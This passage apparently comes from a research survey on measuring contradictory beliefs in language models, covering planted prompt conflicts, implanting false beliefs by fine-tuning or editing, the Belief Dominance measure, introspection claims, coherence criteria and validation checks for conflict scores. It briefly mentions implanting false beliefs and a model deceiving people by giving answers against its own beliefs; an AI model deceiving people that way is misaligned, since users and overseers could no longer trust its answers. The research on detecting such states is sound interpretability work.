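Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, applied the method to programming. They had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters solve Python problems and noted which functions and operators each solution used. Then they gave the model the same problem again and told it that one of those functions or operators was deprecated, meaning programmers should stop using it. They counted the new code as following the prompt if it avoided that item. They did something similar with questions about capitals and Olympic winners.

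They report detecting conflicts with an accuracy of up to 80.65 percent, but their probe predicted which source the answer followed, not whether there was a conflict. The figure also comes from the best layers of the largest model, with a probe trained on the questions and tested on the code. In most layers, accuracy in this transfer test was close to 50 percent, although the probes did very well on the kind of task they were trained on. As with truth probes, high accuracy in one domain is weak evidence of accuracy in another.

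A planted conflict can fail if the model has no firm answer for the prompt to contradict, and this may have happened with the Olympic questions. Bae and colleagues count whatever a model answers without interference as its knowledge, whether or not it is correct. That works for capitals, where the models mostly kept their own answer. On questions about obscure Olympic events, the models mostly followed the prompt, but a small model may only have been guessing in the first place. A test of a conflict score should use only facts that the model states correctly, with high probability, in several wordings.

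The false claim also has to be believable enough to have an effect. It had the least effect when the prompt declared an operator deprecated, which Bae and colleagues find unsurprising, since operators are hardly ever deprecated in Python. At the other extreme, when the prompt named a replacement for a function, the 8-billion-parameter model was much more likely than the smaller ones to use both the old function and the new one in the same program. Such programs are good for testing the scores because both sides of the conflict are visible in the output.

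### Training a model on contradictory facts

If the contradiction is in the training data, the prompt doesn't have to mention it. *Where Knowledge Collides* used short biographies of 2,000 invented people as training data. For 1,000 of them, it added a second biography that differed in one detail, such as the university. One copy of each model trained on all the biographies, and another, the clean model, trained without the second ones. The disputed detail can then be tested with a prompt such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of", which contains neither version.

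The researchers applied the logit lens to layers 21 to 47 of GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and computed the entropy of each layer's prediction. In both copies the entropy fell steadily until layer 40, after which it kept falling towards 0 in the clean model but rose towards 1 in the conflicted one. The other three models, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B, showed the same pattern. The conflict therefore becomes visible much later than the clash between prompt and memory in Llama2-7B, though some of the difference may come from the method, since the logit lens is less reliable in earlier layers.

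The researchers also measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each layer's prediction and the last layer's, but it barely distinguished the two copies, probably because it compares each model with its own final output. If layer 44 gives 0.5 to each of two universities and the last layer does the same, the divergence is 0, even though the evidence is as contradictory as possible. Any score that counts disagreements between layers can miss this kind of conflict. The conflict mass can also miss it when computed with the confidence-based conversion, which treats a reading of 0.5 as missing evidence.

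Entropy detects the conflict but still scores ignorance higher. If a model has never encountered a person and spreads its prediction evenly over 100 universities, the entropy is 6.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split between two. Because the experimenter knows both planted answers, the smaller of their two probabilities is a better check. It is 0.5 for the even split, 0.01 for the unknown person and about 0 for someone with a single biography. A test of this kind should therefore include a third group of invented people who appear in no biography.

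This design can also help show whether a losing answer survives inside the model. When the model gave the answer from a person's second biography, the researchers tried to switch it to the answer from the first. One method copied the attention output of a single layer from the clean model. Another, called JUICE, used nothing from the clean model. It found the 30 attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) that contributed most to the losing answer and amplified them fivefold. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched. The columns for real facts come from DynamicQA, for which the researchers trained the models on both the original passages and versions with an altered fact.

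| Model | Copying one layer, invented people | Copying one layer, real facts | Amplifying 30 heads, invented people | Amplifying 30 heads, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 21.4 | 14.1 | 96.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9 | 42.5 | 91.5 | 57.3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5 | 30.3 | 99.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 | 27.4 | 83.9 | 48.3 |

The high rates for amplification suggest that the losing answer usually remains available in the conflicted model. The evidence would be stronger with a control that tried to elicit a university that appears in neither biography, because amplifying the right heads fivefold might produce an answer the model never learned for that person.

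Every rate is lower for real facts. The researchers attribute this to the original training data, in which both answers occur in ways they can't control. They also found fewer heads that supported only one of the two answers. A score that performs well on invented biographies may therefore do worse on contradictions a model learned from ordinary text.

### Implanting a false belief

The experiment with DynamicQA is close to implanting a belief, because many of the true facts were probably in the model's training data before the extra training. Developers do something similar when they edit a model, changing selected weights so that it gives a new answer to one question. *Where Knowledge Collides* lists the limits of such editing among the causes of contradictory knowledge.

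The drawback of testing a score on an edited model is that the experimenter knows which fact was added but not how much of the old one remains. If the edit replaced "Paris" everywhere, the model has a false belief and no conflict. If it only taught the model to write "New York" after "The capital of France is", the model may still answer "Paris" to other questions, such as where the French parliament meets, and those answers would conflict with the edit. A model that completes the edited sentence with "New York" may be in either state.

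*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) measures the "belief depth" of implanted facts, meaning how robust they are and how far they generalise. Researchers should take these measurements before computing a conflict score. The best test cases are facts for which the model gives the new answer under some wordings and the old answer under others, since both must still be in the model. If the new answer holds in every wording and every linked question, we should expect a low conflict score. A second copy of the model, trained on the same amount of text about true facts, would show how much the extra training alone changes the score.

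### Belief Dominance

Most scores discussed so far reduce a hidden state to a probability or compare it with another vector. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took a different approach in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. Their measure, Belief Dominance, turns each hidden state into text and counts how often a given answer appears:

1. Give the model a question, with or without a contradicting statement, and let it reason in writing before its final answer.
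2. Record the hidden state of every token it writes, at every layer.
3. Take one of these hidden states and insert it into a separate run of the model on the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the hidden state for "x". Let the model continue the sentence. Repeat this for several insertion layers.
4. Give the hidden state a 1 for "Paris" if the word appears in any of the continuations, and a 0 if it doesn't. Do the same for "New York".
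5. Average the ones and zeros for each answer over all N hidden states, and subtract.

BD(b) = (1 / N) Σ ψ(h, b)

difference = BD(b₁) − BD(b₂)

Here ψ(h, b) is the 1 or 0 that hidden state h gets for answer b. Suppose the reasoning is five tokens long and we read four layers, which makes 20 hidden states. The table shows three possible results, with invented counts.

| Case | States with "Paris" | States with "New York" | BD of "Paris" | BD of "New York" | Difference |
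|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear favourite | 16 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Two strong rivals | 14 | 13 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Neither present | 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The difference shows which answer has the higher level, but it can't serve as a conflict score because it doesn't separate conflict from ignorance. It is 0.05 both for two strong answers and for two that are almost absent. The levels therefore have to appear beside the difference, and the smaller level is the natural conflict score. In these cases it is 0.10, 0.65 and 0.05.

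Even the two levels don't show whether the model has both answers at once or switched from one to the other. If "Paris" and "New York" each appear in 10 of the 20 hidden states, they may appear in the same 10, in which case the model has both answers at once. Or "Paris" may fill the first half of the reasoning and "New York" the second, in which case the model has switched. Counting the hidden states that contain both answers would distinguish the two cases.

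The published figures also leave out every token at which neither answer could be decoded in any layer, which makes absent answers look stronger. If all three hits in the last row of the table fall on the same token, dropping the other four tokens leaves four hidden states, and the levels rise from 0.10 and 0.05 to 0.50 and 0.25. In the real data, the median difference for plain factual questions was 0.45 in Gemma and 0.61 in Llama, but only 0.10 and 0.15 with every token included. Anyone who uses the measure to detect ignorance should keep all the tokens.

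### What the manipulations changed

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B on two tasks. In the factual task, they used only questions that the model answered correctly without interference, then introduced a competing false answer in various ways. They used a band of middle-to-upper layers that had given the clearest signal on separate questions. The table gives the median difference over 300 questions per model, with positive values favouring the true answer.

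| What the prompt adds | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A warning that the model's memory is unreliable | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| The rival's name, in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The rival as the answer | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The same, attributed to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same, attributed to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The rival as the answer, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
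| The rival as the answer, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The third row matters most for testing a score. A neutral sentence such as "New York is a city", which names the rival without claiming anything about France, lowered the difference by 0.11 in Gemma and 0.12 in Llama. Asserting the rival as the answer lowered it by a further 0.69 and 0.28. The measure therefore responds to the claim and not just the name, although the name alone accounts for nearly a third of the total drop in Llama.

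Gemma's −0.01 could come from two strong answers or two weak ones. Since it is a median, it could also mean that one answer was stronger on half the questions and the other was stronger on the rest.

The separate levels show that when the models gave the true answer, the false one was often present at a meaningful level too, but when they gave the false answer, the true one had usually almost vanished. For the France prompt, this suggests that a model that answers "Paris" may be more conflicted than one that answers "New York", which would have mostly dropped "Paris" by the upper layers. Llama was an exception when told to trust the user, because more of the true answer remained when it gave the false one.

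In the second task, the models had to identify what a pronoun refers to, as in "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen". Both candidates are already in the sentence, so the prompt doesn't introduce a competing answer. The effects were in the same direction as in the first task but much smaller. For example, replacing a satirical source with an educational one raised the difference by only 0.07 in Gemma and 0.03 in Llama.

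All these results share a weakness. The hidden states come from text that the model is writing, and a model that has just read a false claim is likely to discuss it. If it writes "the user says New York", the hidden states at those words will probably decode to "New York" whatever the model would answer. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave a comparison with the written text to future work. That comparison should test whether Belief Dominance outperforms a simple count of how often each name appears in the reasoning.

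### What the steering experiment shows

To test whether these hidden states influence the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took one from early in the reasoning that decoded to the answer the model had not chosen. They had the model resume writing from that point and added the vector to its hidden states at every tenth token, stopping before the final answer. They rescaled each modified state to its original length, so that only its direction changed.

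The intervention succeeded in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, depending on the model, the task and which answer it amplified. Both extremes come from Gemma on factual questions, where amplifying the false answer succeeded in 85.4 percent of cases and amplifying the true one in 66.7 percent.

These percentages count an intervention as a success if it moves the gap between the two answers' output scores in the intended direction, even if the model's answer stays the same. For example, if an intervention pushes towards the false answer and the true answer's lead falls from 6.0 to 5.9, it counts as a success. By this standard, an intervention with no systematic effect would succeed about half the time.

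The experiment is good evidence that hidden states which decode to an answer can push the model towards it. It is weaker evidence for the measure, since adding a vector for "New York" might make the model favour "New York" even if the number of hidden states that contain it had no influence on the answer. Correlations with the model's output provide some of the missing evidence. On factual questions, the difference in Belief Dominance correlated with the output score of the true answer at 0.73 in Llama and 0.44 in Gemma. In the pronoun task, the correlation was about 0.3 in both models.

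### Predicting Belief Dominance from the names alone

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested whether a model can report its own Belief Dominance. They sorted the levels into low, middle and high, showed the model 30 prompts with their categories, and had it predict the category for new prompts. On factual questions it was right 42 to 54 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. They took this as preliminary evidence that models can monitor their internal states.

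In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether the task requires any access to those states. They trained linear probes on input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words before the first layer processes them. Each probe received only two names, either the subject of the question and the false answer ("France" and "New York") or the true answer and the false one ("Paris" and "New York"), with nothing to indicate that the prompt contained a false claim. The table gives the accuracies on a test set with equal numbers in the three categories.

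| Level to predict | The model itself | Probe on subject and false answer | Probe on both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Llama, false answer | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Gemma, true answer | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Gemma, false answer | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The probes learned from about 450 examples and the models from only 30, so a probe's small lead doesn't show that it is better at the task. But the probes were needed only to show that the information is available in the names, and the extra examples don't weaken that evidence.

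This result undermines the claim about introspection, because if the names alone allow predictions as good as the model's, the model's success doesn't show that it read its hidden states. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had also found that inserting a vector for the false answer while Gemma made its predictions raised predictions of "high" for that answer from 17 to 47 percent. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may compute its prediction from the names, in which case a vector that alters its representation of a name would also alter the prediction.

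The result does not show that Belief Dominance is a bad measure of what hidden states contain, and it does not affect the steering results. Singh and colleagues used the published values without recomputing them. Their probes also can't explain why the same question gets a different value when the prompt credits an encyclopedia instead of Reddit, since the names stay the same.

Comparing raw levels across questions can mislead, though, because part of the level depends on which names are involved. Singh and colleagues suggest that common names may be easier to decode, but they did not test this. Suppose "New York" appears in 30 percent of hidden states when a prompt merely mentions it, and "Ankara" in 10 percent. If asserting each as a false answer adds 20 percentage points, the levels become 50 and 30 percent. The first question then looks more conflicted, although the assertion had the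 same effect in both. Subtracting the level under a mere mention gives 20 points for each.

### A minimal test set

A usable test needs at least three versions of every question, all about a fact that the model reliably gets right.

| Version | Example | Expected conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The capital of France is New York. What is the capital of France? | High |
| No conflict | The capital of France is Paris. What is the capital of France? | Low |
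| Mention only | New York is a city. What is the capital of France? | Low |

The conflict version of each question should be compared with the mention-only version of the same question, so that the effect of the names cancels out. If the conflict version scores higher for 150 of 200 questions, the score ranks 75 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Averages alone can hide a failure, because a few very high scores can raise the average of the whole conflict group.

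The test needs both the second and third versions as controls. A score that only detects the words "New York" would separate the first two versions perfectly, and only the third would reveal this. Without the second version, a score could pass by responding to any sentence that states a capital.

The results are worth reporting separately for questions where the model kept its own answer and questions where it followed the prompt. If the Belief Dominance results hold more widely, the smaller of the two levels should be higher in the first group. A single average would then depend on how often the model followed the prompt, and two models could get different scores for that reason alone.

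A useful fourth version puts a false sentence about something else, such as "The capital of Spain is New York", before the question about France. This sentence names the rival answer and is as odd as the real conflict, but it doesn't contradict the answer to the question. Another experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how much oddness can matter. They told Gemma-3-27B that a researcher might insert a concept into its hidden states, and asked it to report when this happened. It reported an insertion in 11 percent of the trials that had one, and in 49 percent of the trials where nobody had touched the hidden states but the prompt told it to be obsessed with a concept. If a conflict score rises as much for the sentence about Spain as for the one about France, it is probably reacting to the oddness of the prompt.

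## Checking whether a score tracks contradictory beliefs

A score that rises for planted contradictions may still not measure contradictory beliefs. Two opposed readings are evidence of two beliefs only if each comes from something in the model that works like a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to varying degrees. The paper defines the criteria for a single representation, so they need some adapting for an opposed pair.

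### What the criteria demand of an opposed pair

Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right about settled facts that the model should know. Herrmann and Levinstein want this because beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if they help explain its success, and true beliefs do that better than merely reasonable ones. Accuracy limits how often two opposed readings can clash, because at least one is wrong each time they do. If each is right on 95 percent of settled facts, they can clash on at most 10 percent. If they clash on 40 percent, at least one is wrong on 20 percent or more, which makes it a poor candidate for a belief.

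A probe can be accurate by tracking a property that usually accompanies truth, such as being easy to verify online, rather than truth itself. Suppose one probe tracks truth and another tracks what most people believe. For the claim that humans use only 10 percent of their brains, the first might give 0.05 and the second 0.95. Both scores would be correct for what the probes measure, and the model would have no contradictory beliefs.

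Coherence means that the readings roughly obey the rules of probability, stay the same when a sentence is reworded but keeps its meaning, and extend to compound sentences. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained on labelled statements without negations. The probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent once they added negated sentences. CCS was also unreliable on negated sentences.

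Two representations that contradict each other are incoherent together by definition, so each has to be tested for coherence separately. Suppose the first gives 0.95 to "Paris is the capital of France" and 0.05 to its negation. If the second gives 0.05 and 0.95, each is coherent and the pair could reflect two beliefs. If the second gives 0.05 to both sentences, it is incoherent and probably a bad reading of what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein also value coherence because it lets us treat a model as having roughly one view of the world. Asking what the model believes makes less sense as conflict becomes more widespread.

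Uniformity means one decoding method works across subjects. A probe direction that has to be reversed for another subject counts as a different method. If two methods give contradictory readings on one subject, both should therefore also work on subjects where they don't contradict each other. If a "New York" reading appears only after the exact words "The capital of France is", it looks more like a memorised phrase than a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call this criterion pragmatic, and what satisfies it may change as decoding methods improve.

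Use means that the model relies on the representation as one would expect of a belief when it computes its output. In their example, someone who wants to stay dry asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence of use. In an opposed pair, both representations need to influence behaviour in at least some circumstances, because one that never does is stored information rather than a rival belief.

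The criteria allow beliefs to change over time, because a model may revise its view as it reads. The opposed readings should therefore come from the same token. Otherwise, the model may just have updated its belief between them.

Hidden states may not be enough to apply the criteria. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that tools for reading a model's internals face serious problems when researchers use them to identify beliefs, desires or intentions. Behaviour can supply part of the missing evidence. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities they elicited from models with the actions those models took in diagnosis problems. This comes close to testing the use criterion without examining the models' internals.

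### Other explanations for opposed readings

Suppose developers have edited a model to answer "New York" when asked for the capital of France, and two probes now give opposed readings. The model might hold both beliefs but use them in different circumstances. It might say "New York" in a geography quiz but send a visitor to Paris to see the French parliament. If so, the type of question should predict which belief the model uses, and related claims should be consistent within each type. In the quiz, for example, the model should also say that the capital of France is on the Hudson River.

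If a model's beliefs were split into compartments, each representation would work only in its own domain, which would count against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track the truth this way. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. A failure of uniformity therefore can't rule out compartments.

Repeating the identical question rules out differences in context as the reason for a changed answer. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeated questions chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, while models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often did, including on questions about introspection and AI safety. The paper suggests that many of these fine-tuned models are simply broken. Implanting a belief often involves this kind of narrow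 fine-tuning, so tests of a conflict score on implanted beliefs may be using broken models.

Another explanation, suggested by Hess and Levine, is that the model is using a bundle of heuristics with no belief behind them. One heuristic might connect "France" and "capital" with "Paris", while another repeats whichever city the prompt just named. If so, small changes of wording should change the readings, and strengthening the "New York" reading should make the model more likely to say "New York" without changing where it sends the visitor. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) compares such cases to the puzzle that social scientists face when people in another culture behave strangely. It recommends a pragmatic, pluralist approach to deciding when to call behaviour irrational and when to explain it in terms that don't involve reasons.

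The model might also have a single belief that one probe misreads. This is the simplest explanation and should be the default until someone rules it out. If it is correct, a better probe will remove the opposition, and the mistaken reading will have no influence on behaviour.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers some indirect support for this view. It treats the answers to several prompts as imperfect measurements of one latent belief, and estimates how well each prompt measures it. The paper concludes that "belief" is useful for predicting what highly capable models do in screening for kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players hide their roles) and forecasts of social science experiments. But the method assigns one latent belief to each case and is not designed to find two, so its success doesn't show that contradictory beliefs are absent.

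### Whether language models ought to be coherent

Calling incoherent readings a defect assumes that the model ought to be coherent. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that this holds for some language models but not others. In their terms, something is irrational if it breaks norms that apply to it, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if the norms don't apply to it, as with a toaster.

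Hofweber and colleagues argue that the internal states of a model that has only gone through pre-training aren't beliefs. They reason that a false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The standard for the model's states is different, because their function is to help predict the next token in the training text. By this standard, even a detailed internal model of the world is correct if it helps with prediction.

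The training text also contradicts itself. People's beliefs should be consistent because the world they learn from is, but a model that learns contradictory text well might have to reproduce the contradictions. If the text supports both a claim and its negation often enough, a pre-trained model could give each a probability above 0.5 without failing at its task.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that training for truthfulness changes this. When people reward a model for true answers, its internal states can acquire truth as a standard and so become beliefs. The model then has a reason to be coherent, because the theorem that Hess and Levine cite shows that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters reward what they believe to be true, and that this may tie the model's states too weakly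 to the truth.

To apply probability rules to a model, they also need a definition of how strongly it believes something. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways to agree and all the ways to disagree, and ignore everything else:

credence(p) = agree(p) / (agree(p) + disagree(p))

If agreement has a probability of 0.6, disagreement 0.2 and evasive answers 0.2, the credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The definition doesn't require the credences of a claim and its negation to sum to 1, so the model can fail the test.

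*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) raises an objection that applies here. Output probabilities belong to tokens, while degrees of belief belong to propositions, and it is not obvious how to derive the second from the first. For example, by the definition above, the Qwen3 model that always answered "YES" believed even the invalid conclusions, although its output scores largely separated them from the valid ones. Hofweber and colleagues also restrict their definition to "revealed belief", so it can't identify a model that answers contrary to its beliefs. A conflict score can therefore use this definition for the output reading but not for the internal one.

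Herrmann and Levinstein reject a related argument, that a system trained to predict text can't know anything. They argue that tracking the truth may be a means of predicting text, just as humans came to track the truth even though evolution selected them for reproduction. Hofweber and colleagues would reply that a means to prediction is still not a belief, because it is judged by how well it predicts text. The two sides disagree about whether a state counts as a belief because of its purpose or because of what it does. For a conflict score, what the state does matters more, because an experiment can't measure a hidden state's purpose.

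Even when a model is trained to be truthful, an incoherent result can have two causes. Hofweber and colleagues point out that the model may have broken a norm of rationality, or it may have accurately learned contradictions in its training text. They propose separating these causes by training models from scratch on text with a controlled amount of incoherence. In early results, the models' internal probabilities tracked the incoherence of the text, which the researchers take as a sign that the norms have some effect. But a model that merely copied its data would show the same pattern, so this result does not distinguish between the two causes.

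Measurements of model coherence have produced different results. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) tested models on claims with no settled truth value and concluded that the models of that time lacked coherent probabilistic beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, found that larger models pass belief-consistency checks more often.

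*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to rain, and says a match has a 0.8 probability of being cancelled if it rains and 0.2 if it doesn't. The law of total probability then requires an overall cancellation probability of 0.5, so an answer of 0.7 would be incoherent. The most coherent of the seven models was about 4.5 times as coherent as the least. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular questions, was unrelated to the length of the reasoning, and was a sign of error.

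That last finding makes incoherence worth measuring even if no norm forbids it. Dies and colleagues similarly use formal coherence as a reference for measuring departures, without claiming that a model follows the theory. Reporting pre-trained and fine-tuned models separately still makes sense, because the same score may reflect contradictory text in a pre-trained model and a failure of truthfulness training in a fine-tuned one.

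### Rewording and random labels

The checks that follow run from cheap to expensive, and a score that fails an early one may not be worth testing further.

The first check is to compute the score for several wordings of each claim. Good pairs have exactly the same meaning, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". The score fails if it varies as much between wordings of one claim as between different claims. The score of Xu and colleagues, which compares two ethics probes, probably fails this check because the probes' outputs barely correlated between wordings.

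A weak result also limits every later test. If scores for two wordings of the same claims have a correlation of 0.3, and the differences between wordings are random, the score for one wording can't correlate with anything else by more than √0.3, or about 0.55. Averaging over wordings helps. With five wordings, the reliability rises from 0.3 to

(5 × 0.3) / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 0.68

and the ceiling rises to about 0.83.

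The next check uses control probes, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. They trained probes on random labels to see how much of a probe's success comes from its capacity to fit any labels. Large hidden states make this capacity a problem, because a linear probe with 8,192 weights can usually fit any labelling of 1,000 statements perfectly and may then give confident but meaningless readings.

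To check a conflict score, we train two probes on randomly labelled statements, keep everything else unchanged, and compute the score from those probes. This random version should not separate planted conflicts from their controls or predict inconsistent answers. If it does either nearly as well as the real score, the real score fails the check. Repeating the random labelling ten or more times shows how much the random version varies. The check doesn't apply to scores based on the logit lens, because they have no trained probe.

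### Difficulty and partial correlation

Hard questions can raise a conflict score and also make answers inconsistent, even if neither affects the other. Partial correlation estimates how strongly two quantities are related after removing what a third explains:

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²))

In an invented example, x is the conflict score, y is how inconsistently the model answers, and z is difficulty. The correlation between conflict and inconsistency is 0.36, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with difficulty. The partial correlation is

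(0.36 − 0.5 × 0.5) / √(0.75 × 0.75) = 0.11 / 0.75 = 0.15

Squaring the correlations gives the share of variance that conflict accounts for, which falls from 13 percent to about 2 percent. The score fails this check if the partial correlation is indistinguishable from zero, which is likely in small samples even for a sound score. The 95 percent confidence interval for this partial correlation runs from about −0.11 to 0.38 with 62 questions, and from about 0.01 to 0.28 with 200.

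A poor measure of difficulty can make the result look better than it is. Suppose the measure in the example correlates at 0.84 with true difficulty, and its errors are random. Conflict and inconsistency would then each correlate at about 0.6 with true difficulty. Difficulty alone would produce a correlation of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 between them, which would account for the whole association.

Using the model's own error rate to control for question difficulty can remove part of what the score should detect, because contradictory knowledge may itself make a question hard for the model. It is better to measure difficulty independently of the model, for example by the error rate of other models or the number of reasoning steps a question needs. Other models may have learned the same contradictions, so it is worth trying more than one measure.

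### Output confidence

A probe on the hidden states may reveal little beyond what the output probabilities already show. *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured how much of a probe's signal remains after accounting for output confidence. The probes predicted the model's loss on each token of ordinary text. This loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next.

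Carmichael calculated a partial correlation with multiple controls by ranking all the values, removing whatever the controls could explain from both the probe's score and the loss, and correlating what was left. The main controls were the highest next-token probability, as a measure of confidence, and the length of the hidden-state vector. The table shows how adding controls affected the correlation in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

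| Controls | Remaining correlation with loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.549 |
| Output confidence | 0.283 |
| Output confidence and length of the hidden state | 0.282 |
| The same, plus entropy of the output | 0.196 |

Almost all of the first drop comes from output confidence. Across 13 models from six families, the two main controls removed 57.7 percent of the correlation on average, and between 49 and 76 percent in 12 of the models. Carmichael had already trained these probes on the part of the loss that a simple regression on the same controls didn't explain, so a probe trained on the raw loss might lose even more of its correlation.

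The remaining signal seems to be real. In GPT-2, probes trained on shuffled labels averaged a correlation of 0.014, compared with 0.292 for the one trained on the true labels. Carmichael also trained a small network to predict the loss from the last layer. Adding its predictions as a further control cut the probe's correlation at layer 8 from 0.288 to 0.140, so about half of the remaining signal was also available in the last layer.

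The correlation that remains after applying the two main controls depends heavily on the model. It was 0.313 in Mistral 7B but only 0.093 in Llama 3.1 8B, even though the two models have the same number of layers and attention heads and the same hidden-state size. Carmichael treats values up to 0.15 as too close to noise. A conflict score that passes this check in one model therefore needs to be tested again in each other model.

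These probes predict token loss rather than truth or conflict, so the 57.7 percent figure does not estimate how much a conflict score would lose. Truth probes, for example, work well in Llama 3.1 8B. But the result shows that a probe's raw correlation with errors can be about twice what it adds to the information in the output, and the same control is easy to run on a conflict score. The score fails if the control reduces its correlation with inconsistent or wrong answers to that of the random-label probes.

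A score that compares an internal reading with the model's answer is computed partly from output confidence, so the score and output confidence can't be independent. The fair test is whether combining the score with the output probabilities gives better predictions than using the output probabilities alone.

### Agreement between scores and intervention

If several scores measure the same conflict, they should rank the same questions similarly. The readings have to come from different sources, because the absolute difference and the conflict mass of the same two probes will largely agree whatever the probes measure. It is better to compare a two-probe score with Belief Dominance.

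Some agreement between two scores is expected even without any conflict, because both may correlate with difficulty. If each has a correlation of 0.6 with difficulty and they have nothing else in common, they will have a correlation of 0.36 with each other. The comparison therefore needs the same controls for difficulty and output confidence, and the scores fail if their agreement disappears once those controls are applied.

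Low agreement between scores on ordinary questions is harder to interpret, because the scores may measure different things. A model that revises its answer halfway through its layers could get a high layer score and a low two-probe score, and both would be correct. Planted conflicts that visibly affect the model's answers give a clearer test, since any valid score should tend to rise when they are present.

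The most demanding check is intervention, in which researchers strengthen one reading and see whether the score and the behaviour both change. An easy mistake is to steer and measure with the same probe. If w holds the probe's weights, adding αw to the hidden state h changes the weighted sum to

w · (h + αw) = w · h + α|w|²

With |w| = 1 and α = 6, the intervention raises the probe's sum from −3 to 3 and its reading from 0.05 to 0.95, even if the model doesn't use the direction w. The score after the intervention should therefore come from separately trained probes at a later layer.

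Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and answers "Paris" six times and "New York" four times, with one reading favouring each answer. Weakening the "New York" reading should lower the conflict score and make "Paris" more frequent. It should also affect answers that depend on the capital without naming it, such as where the model would send a letter to the French president. In a model that consistently answers "Paris", strengthening a "New York" reading should raise the score and make the answers less consistent.

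The test fails if the score changes but the behaviour doesn't, because the probe is then reading something the model doesn't use. It also fails if the behaviour changes without the score, which means the score misses something that affects behaviour, or if random directions of the same length work equally well. Success is harder to define for beliefs than for grammar, as Herrmann and Levinstein explain. If researchers change a noun from singular to plural inside a model, the verb should change too. But a belief's effect on behaviour depends on what else the model is doing, and a model trying to deceive someone would use its true beliefs to give false answers.

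The steering experiments with Belief Dominance and with the ethics probes cover only part of this check, because an effect on the output doesn't show that the score tracks the conflict.

No family of scores has fully passed any of the checks. In the table, "partly passed" means that the results were mixed or incomplete. Some verdicts are based on tests of the readings used to compute a score, because no one has run the same test on the score itself.

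| Check | Statement and negation | Two probes | Layers | Internal reading and answer | Belief Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Failed | Failed | Not faced | Failed | Not faced |
| Random labels | Not faced | Not faced | Does not apply | Partly passed | Does not apply |
| Difficulty | Not faced | Not faced | Not faced | Not faced | Not faced |
| Output confidence | Not faced | Not faced | Partly passed | Partly passed | Not faced |
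| Agreement between scores | Not faced | Not faced | Not faced | Partly passed | Not faced |
| Intervention | Not faced | Failed | Not faced | Partly passed | Partly passed |

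## Calibrating a conflict score against known errors

Calibration uses questions with known answers to find the error rate at each value of a conflict score. A conflict mass of 0.8 might correspond to an error rate of 15 percent in one model and 60 percent in another, so it can't be read as an 80 percent chance of error. Calibration doesn't replace the checks in the previous section, because a score can predict mistakes without measuring conflict.

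### The procedure

1. Collect questions with verified answers. Short factual questions with one right answer work best, because ambiguous ones can make a good answer look wrong. The probes must not have seen any of them in training.
2. Run the model and record its answer, the conflict score and the output probabilities. Fix the formula, layers and probes before anyone grades the answers, so that nobody can adjust the score to fit the errors.
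3. Grade the answers. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, had Llama-3.1-70B compare each answer with a reference answer, and left out refusals. A manual check of 300 grades found one disagreement.
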